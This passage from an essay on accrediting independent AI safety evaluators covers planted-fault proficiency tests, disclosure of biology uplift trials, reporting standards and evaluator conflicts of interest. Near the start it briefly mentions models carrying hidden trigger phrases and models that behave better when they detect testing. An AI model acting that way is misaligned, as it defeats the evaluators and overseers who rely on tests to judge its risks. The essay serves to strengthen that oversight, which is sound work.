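Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, or require different skills. An evaluator that is good at finding hidden trigger phrases may be poor at noticing that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Passing the accreditation test is therefore good evidence that an evaluator can find the kinds of fault included in it, but weaker evidence that it can find other kinds.

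Many evaluations produce a score instead of a list of faults, and for these the organiser can borrow the z-score that laboratories use. This is the evaluator's result minus the reference value, divided by the standard deviation that the organiser allows. Suppose careful testing has shown that a reference model can answer 62 per cent of a set of hard questions, and the organiser allows a standard deviation of 4 points. An applicant reports 51 per cent:

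z = (51 − 62) / 4 = −2.75

By the usual convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one of 3 or more in either direction is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. The applicant's result is questionable, so the organiser would investigate before deciding whether the applicant had failed.

Such a low score suggests that the applicant failed to draw out the model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this skill "capability elicitation" and warns that evaluators who do it badly can seriously misjudge what a model can do. The applicant may have used clumsy prompts, cut the model's answers short or counted refusals as wrong answers. It may also have graded too strictly, so the organiser would need to read the transcripts. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that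 is too high, because it makes the model look safer than it is. An applicant that reported 73 per cent would have a z-score of +2.75, which might point to lenient grading or leaked questions.

The allowed deviation also has to be realistic. If each evaluator drew its own hundred questions from a large pool, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, more than the 4 allowed. The organiser should give everyone the same questions or use several hundred. The reference value could also be wrong, because 62 per cent is only the best result earlier testers achieved, whereas with planted faults the organiser knows the answer. A very skilled applicant might score higher and seem to be in error.

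ISO/IEC 17011 does not allow an accreditation body to offer proficiency testing as a service, because it would be judging evaluators partly on a product it sold them. A separate organisation would normally run the tests and pass on the results. However, the standard lists "measurement audits" among a body's own assessment techniques. In these audits, the applicant measures something whose value the assessors already know, so an accreditation body could keep a few reference models for this purpose.

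The accreditation body would have to keep these reference tests secret. If the weaker evaluator learned about eight of the 20 faults from an earlier applicant, it would need to find only eight of the remaining 12, and its chance of passing would rise from 5 to about 44 per cent. Developers must not see the questions either, or contamination would spoil later reference scores.

The test will not stay secret forever, because every applicant sees part of it and staff change jobs. The body should therefore plant new faults for each round, and it could release retired reference models as practice material, provided they contain nothing hazardous. It also has to update the tests as models change, since a set of faults suited to a chatbot would be a poor measure of an evaluator's ability to test agents that work unsupervised for days.

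### The decision and the public list

At the end of the assessment, the assessors tell the applicant in writing where it fell short, and the accreditation body sets a deadline for explaining the cause and fixing the problem. The assessors may point out a flaw, such as graders being able to guess which volunteers had used the model, but they must not recommend a specific solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next assessment.

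ISO/IEC 17011 requires the accreditation body to give the assessors' report to a competent person or committee who took no part in the assessment and who makes the decision. This is a useful safeguard because assessors who have spent weeks with an applicant may come to like its staff or want to justify the effort. But the decision-makers mostly see what the assessors wrote down, so in AI they should also receive the proficiency test results directly from the test organiser.

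If the body grants accreditation, it adds the evaluator to a public list with its scope, locations, start date and the standard it met. An evaluator may not use its accreditation to suggest that the accreditation body has approved a product. This rule doesn't bind the evaluator's clients, so a developer might describe its model as "independently accredited". An AI scheme should require evaluators to forbid this in their client contracts.

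The body must also publish suspensions and withdrawals, but the standard does not require it to list the applicants it refused and treats most other information from the process as confidential. The standard also allows a body to limit access to some entries in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. Outsiders would need more than this minimum to judge how strict the body is. The number of refusals and the overall proficiency scores would be enough to start.

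### Checks after accreditation

Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation lasts at most five years before a full reassessment, and the accreditation body must assess a sample of the evaluator's work at least every two years. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a report for the UK's communications regulator comparing 11 schemes, found that most required periodic renewal, often every year. Two years is too long for AI evaluation, since an evaluator could see several generations of models in that time. Annual checks and a new proficiency test for each major change in the technology would be more sensible, though more expensive.

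Between scheduled visits, the evaluator must promptly tell the body about significant changes in its ownership, management, key staff or resources. For instance, if the biology evaluator lost its only virologist, the body might have to restrict its scope until it hired another. The body can also carry out an extra assessment after a complaint. It must not reveal the complainant's identity to the evaluator without the complainant's consent, which should help employees who see a report being softened.

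The most demanding check is re-performance, in which a second evaluator with equal access repeats the audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. In the biology case, new biologists could grade the same sixty plans, a cheaper, partial check that would expose careless grading. A full repeat with sixty new volunteers could also expose mistakes in recruitment or supervision.

Even if both trials are sound, with trials of this size chance alone would make the measured uplifts differ by more than half a standard deviation about one time in six. The accreditation body must therefore decide in advance how large a gap would count as evidence against the first evaluator. A large gap also doesn't show which evaluator was wrong, so someone has to compare the two sets of records. The developer must also keep a copy of the model exactly as the first evaluator tested it, and the body would have to require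 this through the evaluator's contract.

The accreditation body could repeat a random selection of audits, since repeating every one would be far too expensive. If it repeated one in ten, an evaluator that did ten careless audits would have about a 65 per cent chance of having at least one repeated. That risk may be enough to discourage careless work, provided that evaluators cannot tell in advance which audits the body will choose.

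When an evaluator no longer meets the requirements, the accreditation body can reduce the scope of its accreditation, temporarily suspend all or part of it, or withdraw it. The evaluator must then inform affected clients. If there is evidence of fraud or of deliberately false or hidden information, the body must begin withdrawing accreditation. ANAB, a US accreditation body, adopts this rule in *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information* and also applies it to deliberate violations of ANAB's own terms.

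Neither 17011 nor usual practice settles what happens to evaluations the evaluator has already finished. If the biology evaluator lost its accreditation for poor grading, the public would want to know whether to disregard its earlier reports. The accreditation body should publish which period and type of work it doubts, and the developer should have to find another evaluator for any model still in use.

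An evaluator can appeal against a refusal, suspension or withdrawal, and people who had no part in the original decision must make or approve the new one. But the grounds for appeal may be narrow. ANAB's *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022) limits them to whether the body followed the applicable procedures, so an evaluator that thought the reference score of 62 per cent was wrong might be unable to challenge it. Because experts still disagree about methods, an AI scheme should let a technical panel hear such cases, with members who are allowed to see the secret test.

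### Who oversees the accreditation body

Accreditation bodies mostly check one another. A single worldwide association, Global ACI, replaced two older ones on 1 January 2026, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*, published by APAC, the regional association for Asia and the Pacific. Global ACI runs an arrangement through which its members' accreditations are recognised abroad (Global ACI, 2026). IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* explains that confidence in the system rests on peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies examine each other against ISO/IEC 17011. A body that fails could lose its international recognition, so it has a strong reason to follow the rules.

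Peer evaluation is good at finding a body that skips observations or lets assessors make the final decisions. It is less likely to find one that follows every step but sets its pass mark too low, because 17011 contains no pass marks. The visiting peers might know a lot about accreditation but little about AI. They may also be reluctant to be harsh because they know others will soon evaluate them.

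The proposal by Brundage and colleagues includes government approval of the standards, which could help with the pass mark. Their precedents include FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the electrical grid. Both are private organisations that work under government authority. The main drawback is that official standards often take years to change. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lasting goals with practices that can change. For example, a government might approve the requirement that evaluators find most of the serious faults, and let the accreditation body decide every few months which faults to plant.

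Governments should stay out of individual accreditation decisions. ISO/IEC 17011 does not allow these decisions to require approval from anyone outside the accreditation body. A minister could then reject a weak standard, but could not get a favoured evaluator accredited after it had failed, or block one that had embarrassed a company the government backs.

The standard also requires accreditation bodies to involve interested parties in protecting impartiality, with no single group dominating. An advisory committee would satisfy this, but Brundage and colleagues propose board seats for outsiders, which would give them more power. Biosecurity researchers, insurers or consumer advocates could fill these seats. They would have less to lose from punishing a well-known evaluator, but many would depend on the staff to explain the technical evidence. They would be more effective if they could order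 a re-performance and read the full results. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for regular public reports on audit quality, including how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

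## The case for public disclosure, in full or by audience

Under accreditation, the public relies on checks it cannot see. Advocates of disclosure want evaluators to publish enough for outsiders to do the checking themselves. Under full disclosure, the evaluator in the biology case would put everything online: the protocol, the hundred questions and their answers, the sixty volunteers' plans, the graders' marks and the model's replies.

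### The argument for publishing everything

One argument is that safety testing should meet the standards of science. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers present their tests in the style of scientific papers, and that several say they treat safety as a science. But scientific work earns its credibility partly through "sufficient transparency to allow others to scrutinize, replicate, and build upon findings", and developers' reports often omit basic details. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, for example, it converted a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the score only if OpenAI documents what it changed.

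Openness also lets more people look for mistakes. Suppose the grading guide in the biology case contains a subtle error. An accreditation body's assessor has a 30 per cent chance of spotting it, and an outside expert, who has less time, has a 10 per cent chance. Two assessors working independently would find it about half the time, and twenty outside experts would find it 88 per cent of the time. But two outside experts would find it only 19 per cent of the time, so the argument depends on enough qualified people reading what evaluators publish. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation and concluded that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do.

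Publication also helps others repeat a result. With the plans and the grading guide, other biologists could re-mark the trial, and a statistician could recalculate the uplift in an afternoon. Rerunning the hundred questions on the model is harder, because the evaluator may have used a version without refusals that the developer never released. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not let others repeat a test that used a private version of a model. Full replication would also require the developer to give others access to the model.

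Disclosure can also expose conflicts of interest, which readers can then take into account. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on lessons for AI from older kinds of audit, warns of auditors compromised by companies that chose, paid or employed them, and of companies that hid findings behind non-disclosure agreements. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several possible conflicts among AI evaluators by reading public pages. METR disclosed that one member of a team assessing Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job. Anthropic had also invested in Goodfire 19 months before OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman does not show that either tie affected a finding, and it is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

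If everything is public, anyone can check it without permission. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) judges independence by who controls the model access, computing power and money, and by whether participants can publish, repeat and continue an evaluation. It applies these criteria to Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents and finds no public record of how long Kenya's access would last or whether it could be renewed. By this measure, a competent and honest evaluator could still lack independence, because the developer decides when its access ends. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Accreditation would still require faith in an institution, in this case the accreditor.

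Some prominent advocates of disclosure want only part of an evaluation made public. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the field of algorithm auditing and recommended mandatory disclosure of the key components of audit findings, so that peers could review them. They also recommended formal evaluation of auditors, possibly including accreditation, so they saw the two approaches as compatible. McCaslin and colleagues would let evaluators withhold hazardous details such as the biology answers.

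The case for full disclosure is therefore strongest for methods, statistics and conflicts of interest, which help critics but are of little use to attackers. It is weakest for the answer key, because publishing it is irreversible and an evaluator that withholds it can still publish it later.

### The White House's unpublished framework

The same dispute has arisen over the rules for reviewing models. In June 2026, an executive order gave US officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework under which the government would examine frontier models before release. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to show the framework only to companies that might take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among those that reviewed a draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations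 objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the White House was keeping the framework secret for national security or to avoid outside comment.

On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that it had "an unequivocal duty" to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

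The signatories mainly argued that a government that sees the most capable models first, and can restrict public access to them, should tell the public what rules it follows. According to Forlini, the US government had used this power in June, when it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by putting them under export controls. The signatories also worried that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and make regulatory capture easier. They thought members of Congress, who were considering their own rules for frontier AI, needed to see the framework too. They also predicted that secrecy would reduce public trust, but gave no evidence for this.

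The signatories' demand is easier to meet than full disclosure of evaluations, because most rules can be public without revealing any test. The government could say which models it reviews, how long its reviews take and what happens if a model does badly, while keeping its questions about pathogens secret. An accreditation body could likewise publish most of its rules. If it shared its requirements only with established evaluators, it would give them the same unfair advantage that ARI fears large developers will gain.

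### Separate versions for different readers

Layered disclosure is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing a short summary. Evaluators would publish by default and withhold only what they have a specific reason to withhold. The Canadian AI Safety Institute sets out this approach in a post on ISED's website, and UK AISI describes the post as "a case for maximum transparency".

At a minimum, the public would learn the test's purpose, methods, settings and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. In the biology summary, the evaluator would have to report much more than "no meaningful uplift". If software marked the hundred answers, the evaluator would name the grading model, give its prompt and say how many marks a person had checked. The evaluator would also say what kind of user the test represented, because a finding about novices who ask each question once may not hold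 for an attacker who asks it in hundreds of ways.

The Canadian institute's post gives hazardous content, attack methods and reusable test items as examples of what to withhold. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include company secrets, so the post offers little support for hiding an embarrassing result for commercial reasons.

The evaluator would then prepare different versions for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result without being able to misuse it. Trusted bodies, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight organisations, may get more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need the details of any weakness to fix it. The versions need not run in order from least to most detailed. For example, a trusted body might see all hundred biology questions, while the developer sees none of those the evaluator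 plans to reuse.

Evaluators need to write even the public version carefully, because readers can infer more than it states. If the evaluator reported that the model answered nearly every question about one laboratory step correctly, an attacker would know to ask the model for help with that step. ISED therefore advises evaluators to consider what people could infer from each detail.

Keeping some questions secret also helps the evaluator detect whether models have trained on the published ones. It could publish fifty of the hundred questions, keep the other fifty secret and compare later models' scores on each half. If the halves were equally hard and a model did much better on the public half, it had probably trained on those questions. The Canadian institute thinks impartial outside organisations are well suited to holding the secret half.

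METR has already tried a form of layered disclosure. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms did not prevent METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models covered were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

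Anthropic's right to redact was still very broad. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would allow redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Although the letter, unlike the Canadian post, expressly protects intellectual property, it would not let a developer remove a sentence merely because it was unflattering.

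### What reporting standards require, and what evaluators publish

An evaluator that chooses what to publish can leave out whatever makes it look bad. Reporting standards make such gaps easier to see. Audit Cards cover evaluations of any kind, STREAM covers chemical and biological tests, and AEF-1 covers the terms on which evaluators work.

On an audit card, evaluators report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues also want them to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card also covers when the findings will go out of date, which evaluators could easily overlook. The biology evaluator might say that its result no longer holds if the developer retrains the model or connects it to laboratory equipment.

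Staufer and colleagues then checked how much of this evaluators and developers already reported. They scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 2 points for thorough reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 0 for none. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluation covered (1.25). They were much lower for access and resources (0.35) and the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how the evaluators were selected and paid. Only seven reports gave any information about access and resources, and three about integrity. Those three mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores. No report specified when its findings would expire.

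Outside evaluators' reports scored only slightly higher than developers' reports. The seven from Apollo Research, METR or government institutes averaged just under 1, compared with about 0.8 for the developers' 13. All seven scored zero on integrity. The outside evaluators published nothing in these reports about how they were chosen or paid, even though their independence mattered most.

These scores are only a rough guide because the sample is small, the scale is coarse, and the scores measure what a report includes rather than the quality of the evaluation. They also predate METR's agreement with Anthropic, whose terms METR has published. Evaluators were also under little policy pressure to improve. Of the 21 laws, official frameworks and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight required or recommended reporting on integrity and only two on access.

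STREAM is more detailed. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, of which about 22 or 23 apply to a typical test, because some concern only human graders and others only software. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues had five people score the same two reports to check whether the criteria were clear, and then revised the wording.

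Several criteria would help a reader of the biology summary. The developer must say which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous skill, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one of STREAM's examples, science undergraduates score 60 per cent on a laboratory test. A model that scores lower probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because the multiple-choice test is easier than real laboratory work. Without such a threshold, a reader would not know whether a score of 58 per cent was worrying. The developer must also report how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements over what they mean.

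STREAM also requires at least one sample question and answer, which can be heavily redacted. McCaslin and colleagues give an example that hides the pathogen and the method but shows what kind of task the model faced, roughly how long the answer was and how the question ranked in difficulty. If another detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the developer's own report.

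STREAM's main limitation is that it measures only reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it fully. The standard is also meant for sets of questions. It has preliminary guidance for trials with human volunteers, but meeting the 28 criteria would not be enough for the sixty-person trial.

In December 2025, AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for evaluator independence. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including shares held by the developer's competitors. The Forum names METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters, but staff of all three helped to write the standard. Adoption by organisations that had no part in writing it would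 be better evidence of its influence.

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. A question on its checklist is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, so the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could be recorded as a "No". A researcher who had recently left OpenAI also worked on a METR report about the company, and this did not appear as a conflict on the checklist. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, although a competitor's stake in the evaluator must be disclosed.

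These are fair criticisms of the wording, and the Forum could fix most of them by adding a time limit and covering pending job offers and control by competitors. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's hope of future access, which is harder to fix. Almost every evaluator of frontier models hopes to be invited back, so declaring this on a checklist would not help readers tell them apart.

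### One biology evaluation under three systems

The table shows what each reader would learn about the biology evaluation under the three systems.

| Reader | Full disclosure | Layered disclosure | Accreditation with a short public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The protocol, all 100 questions and answers, all 60 plans and marks, and the model's replies | The number of volunteers, model version, refusal settings, results with margins of error, limitations, conflicts of interest and a redacted sample question | The conclusion, the evaluator's name and the fact that it is accredited |
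| A vetted body | The same as the public | The public version plus the questions, answers, plans, marks and any jailbreaks | The evaluator's procedures and a sample of its past work, which may or may not include this trial |
| The developer | The same as the public | The public version plus detailed findings and any flaws to fix, but not the questions the evaluator will reuse | The full report, without any questions that the contract protects |

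How much these differences matter depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose the evaluator left the model's refusals switched on, so the volunteers got less help than a determined attacker would. Any informed reader could notice this under full or layered disclosure. If the evaluator were instead accredited and published only a short summary, the public could not notice it, and the accreditation body would find out only if it inspected this trial.

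If eight of the hundred answers in the key were wrong, full disclosure would again let any biologist find the errors. Layered disclosure would leave the checking to the vetted body, which might have only one or two people with the relevant knowledge. An accreditation body that re-examined one evaluation in ten would have at most a 10 per cent chance of finding them.

Accreditation has the advantage when the developer has pressured the evaluator. If the developer had asked for the milder wording, the published data would not show the request, but an accreditation body that read the earlier drafts might find it. However, the milder wording would do less harm under full or layered disclosure, because readers could see the size of the uplift and the margin of error.

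For this evaluation, layered disclosure gives the public most of the benefit of full disclosure without giving attackers the answers. A statistician could work out from the group sizes alone how large an uplift the trial might have missed. The main drawback is that few people can check the questions, so the public depends on how well the vetted body does its job.

### Deciding who counts as trusted

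Layered disclosure works only if someone decides who may see the restricted version. ISED does not explain how an organisation outside government would qualify to see hazardous datasets. STREAM's independent statements raise the same problem, because if the developer can choose who writes them, it can choose someone lenient, just as it can when it hires an evaluator.

An accreditation body could fill this gap by checking organisations' expertise, independence and security, accrediting those that pass specifically to review biological evaluations, and publishing the list. One of these organisations could then read the biology questions and report, for example, that they covered the steps where novices usually fail and that correcting eight wrong answers had not changed the conclusion. The public would learn far more from this report than from the original evaluator's accreditation.

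Accreditation should not give an organisation the right to see every restricted file. A competent reviewer may not need a particular set of questions, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each organisation with a copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5 per cent with five organisations and 39 per cent with fifty.

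A short list is safer, but it brings back the objection to gatekeepers. Universities and evaluators in poorer countries might be unable to afford the required security, and the accreditation body might favour organisations it already knew. It could reduce these risks by publishing its criteria, giving reasons when it refuses an applicant and letting new reviewers work on the premises of an organisation that already holds the material. People who think everyone should be able to check would still object, but the usual alternative for hazardous material is to let even fewer people check it.

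Accreditation, in turn, depends on disclosure. Suppose the developer states on its page that an accredited evaluator found no meaningful uplift. A reader could easily be misled without knowing that the accreditation covers only tests of text-based models with novices. To use the result, the reader needs to know the accreditation's scope, the model version, how much access and time the evaluator had, and whether the conclusion depends on anything withheld. Publishing these facts would rarely help an attacker.

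An accreditation body could therefore require evaluators to publish a completed audit card, or a STREAM report for biological question sets, with every evaluation. Staufer and colleagues worry that the extra work would burden small organisations. They also acknowledge that readers cannot easily verify what an evaluator discloses. The accreditation body could verify a sample of the cards by comparing them with the evaluators' contracts, test logs and draft reports.

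## The case against accrediting evaluators now

Business groups, civil-society organisations and researchers have objected to formal schemes for outside evaluation. They doubt that an accreditation body would know what to require of evaluators, or that its approval would do more good than harm. Most of these objections are to a particular design or to starting too early, so they don't rule out a better scheme.

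### Too few standards to apply

In July 2025, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce asked state senators to reject a bill that would make AI auditors register with the state. She called it premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of the hearing, quotes her as saying that a registry without such standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". A California Legislature analysis records the same complaint from a wider coalition that included the trade group TechCA.

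The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, so it has a reason to favour delay, but the problem is real. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) pointed out in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that nobody had settled what an AI audit should examine, or whether a system should pass at 50, 80 or 81 per cent. A year later, Groves and colleagues found that the field was still fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc.

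Early rules might also hold back better methods. Suppose an accreditation body approves the biology evaluator partly because it ran a trial with sixty volunteers, and researchers later find that written plans are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. The evaluator would keep its approval for a method that experts no longer trusted, and its rivals would have copied that method to get approved too.

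Supporters of the California bill replied that it asked for much less than its critics feared. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill did not require audits or prescribe how to do them. It would list auditors publicly and hold them to minimum standards of transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct, which the analysis expected to help good practice develop. This is a fair defence of registration but a weaker one of accreditation. Even with registration, people who see an auditor on an official list may assume that somebody has checked its competence.

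Another reply is that nobody will write detailed criteria until a law calls for them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post about New York's frontier AI law, concedes that no authoritative standard exists for an adequate assessment, but argues that legislators should require the assessment anyway and let regulators set the criteria later. California has done roughly this. The governor signed the registration bill and a companion bill in September 2026, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until January 2029 to open the registry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California's rules might diverge from national and international standards that are still developing.

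The Chamber's objection is about timing, and it is stronger for some requirements than for others. An accreditation body could already require evaluators to declare their shareholdings and keep their answer keys secure. It should not accredit anyone for a type of test until experts can say what makes a test of that type good, and it should state publicly which types don't yet meet that condition.

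### Approval that protects companies

A skilled and honest evaluator can still assess the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, and even "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Center cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to have much effect on how employers behave.

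In the biology case, a developer could truthfully announce that an accredited evaluator had found no meaningful uplift, even though the trial covered only novices and did not test for more common harms, such as unfair treatment of job applicants. If someone later misused the model, the developer could tell a court that it had relied on an officially approved expert. Customers and regulators might have been more careful without the official approval.

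A confidentiality agreement could further protect the developer by hiding an assessment from regulators. The post on New York's law compares this to a solved crime that never reaches the prosecutor, and proposes banning such agreements. An accreditation body could do the same by refusing to accredit any evaluator whose contracts stop it from reporting to the authorities.

Faveri and colleagues worry about competition between the organisations that train and credential auditors, since each can attract customers by being cheaper and quicker. Accreditation bodies could compete in the same way. If one lowered the pass mark in the test with 20 planted faults from 16 to 14, a weaker evaluator's chance of passing would rise from 5 to 25 per cent, while nearly all the better evaluators would have passed at 16 anyway. If applicants were split evenly between the two kinds, about five in six of the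 extra evaluators accredited would be weaker ones.

Faveri and colleagues want governments to prevent such a race by requiring a minimum level of training and credentialing. A single accreditation body would also prevent one, but it would have less reason to be quick or cheap.

The risk of false assurance is an argument against designing accreditation carelessly. The Center accepts that outside assessment can be useful and wants policymakers to design it well. A scheme could require evaluators to name the main risks they did not test, next to the conclusion and in the same size type. Legislators could also refuse to give developers legal protection just for hiring an accredited evaluator.

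### Evaluators who depend on the companies they test

Even if the biology evaluator passes every test of competence, the developer still chooses it, pays it and decides whether to invite it back. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe several ways this can affect its judgment. A small evaluator may rely on regular contracts from one company. Its staff may have come from AI companies and hold shares they cannot yet sell, or they may hope to work for the developer later. Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen's accountants had professional licences, but these did not remove the conflict.

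Accreditation can counter an evaluator's incentive to soften its findings, but only if the penalty for doing so is large. Suppose an evaluator thinks that reporting an unwelcome finding would cut its chance of another $1 million contract from 90 to 50 per cent. Reporting the finding would then cost it $400,000 on average. If the accreditation body repeats one audit in ten and always notices softened wording, the penalty would have to cost the evaluator $4 million to offset that loss. Losing accreditation might cost that much if the law required developers to use accredited evaluators, but might cost very little otherwise.

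Koivula and Tlaie propose instead to reduce the conflict of interest at its source by having AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. At the prices Brundage and colleagues suggest, $10 million would buy at most about ten audits at the second of their four levels.

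A pooled fund would keep an evaluator from losing income when it annoys one developer, but it might still lose income if it annoyed all of them, because companies that contribute voluntarily can stop. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supply the first money, so the fund would need a firm legal barrier between its donors and its funding decisions. Philanthropic money would help, but philanthropic donors can have interests too. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1, the evaluators' own independence standard, does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies.

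When a third party assigns evaluators, developers cannot choose their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide who audits whom. An evaluator could then publish an unwelcome finding without losing its next job. However, the fees would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditors might leave. A clearinghouse also needs enough evaluators to choose from. If only five were competent to run biology trials and three had ties to the developer, it could assign only the other two.

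From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The state leaves the choice of auditor to developers. Such a law creates demand for evaluators without making them less dependent on their clients.

Cooling-off periods restrict auditors from taking jobs at the companies they audit. An early version of California's registration bill, as summarised by the California Legislature, would have barred an auditor from accepting a job at an audited company for 12 months after finishing the audit. This makes a job offer less tempting, but it doesn't cover people who move from AI companies to auditors. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, appeared as a contributor on the system card for its GPT-4o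 model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. To cover such cases, a rule would have to apply to auditors' past work as well as their future jobs. In such a small field, long bans in both directions could leave some audits without anyone qualified to do them. Bak-Coleman points to a milder rule that American heart specialists use when writing medical guidelines, which lets a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects.

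Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period, as Britain requires of listed companies' auditors. However, each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter suggests that developers embed several evaluators at once and let them publicly state where their conclusions differ. A developer that wanted milder wording would then have to persuade all of them. The letter also proposes barring evaluators from other significant business with the company, which would have ruled out Andersen's consulting work for Enron.

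None of these remedies gives evaluators access to a developer's models. A fund can pay for a biology trial, but only the developer can supply the version of the model that does not refuse requests. Evaluators would need a legal right to access, or at least the arrangement Koivula and Tlaie suggest, which includes sanctions for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference.

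Evaluators' dependence on developers is a serious objection to any scheme that checks evaluators' skill but lets developers hire them. Even a fund or clearinghouse must have some way to decide which evaluators qualify, though, so this isn't an objection to accreditation itself. Koivula and Tlaie would begin with basic eligibility rules, such as a record of testing and good internal security, and add formal accreditation once there are standards to base it on.

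### Evaluators who cannot afford to apply

If fees, paperwork and security measures cost an applicant $60,000 a year, a firm with a budget of $6 million would spend 1 per cent of it on accreditation, while a university group with $300,000 would spend 20 per cent. Firms that already sell accredited assessments, such as Desai's Schellman, would find the paperwork familiar. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, lists academics, civil-society groups and law firms among those who assess AI systems, and writes of a "global AI assurance divide".

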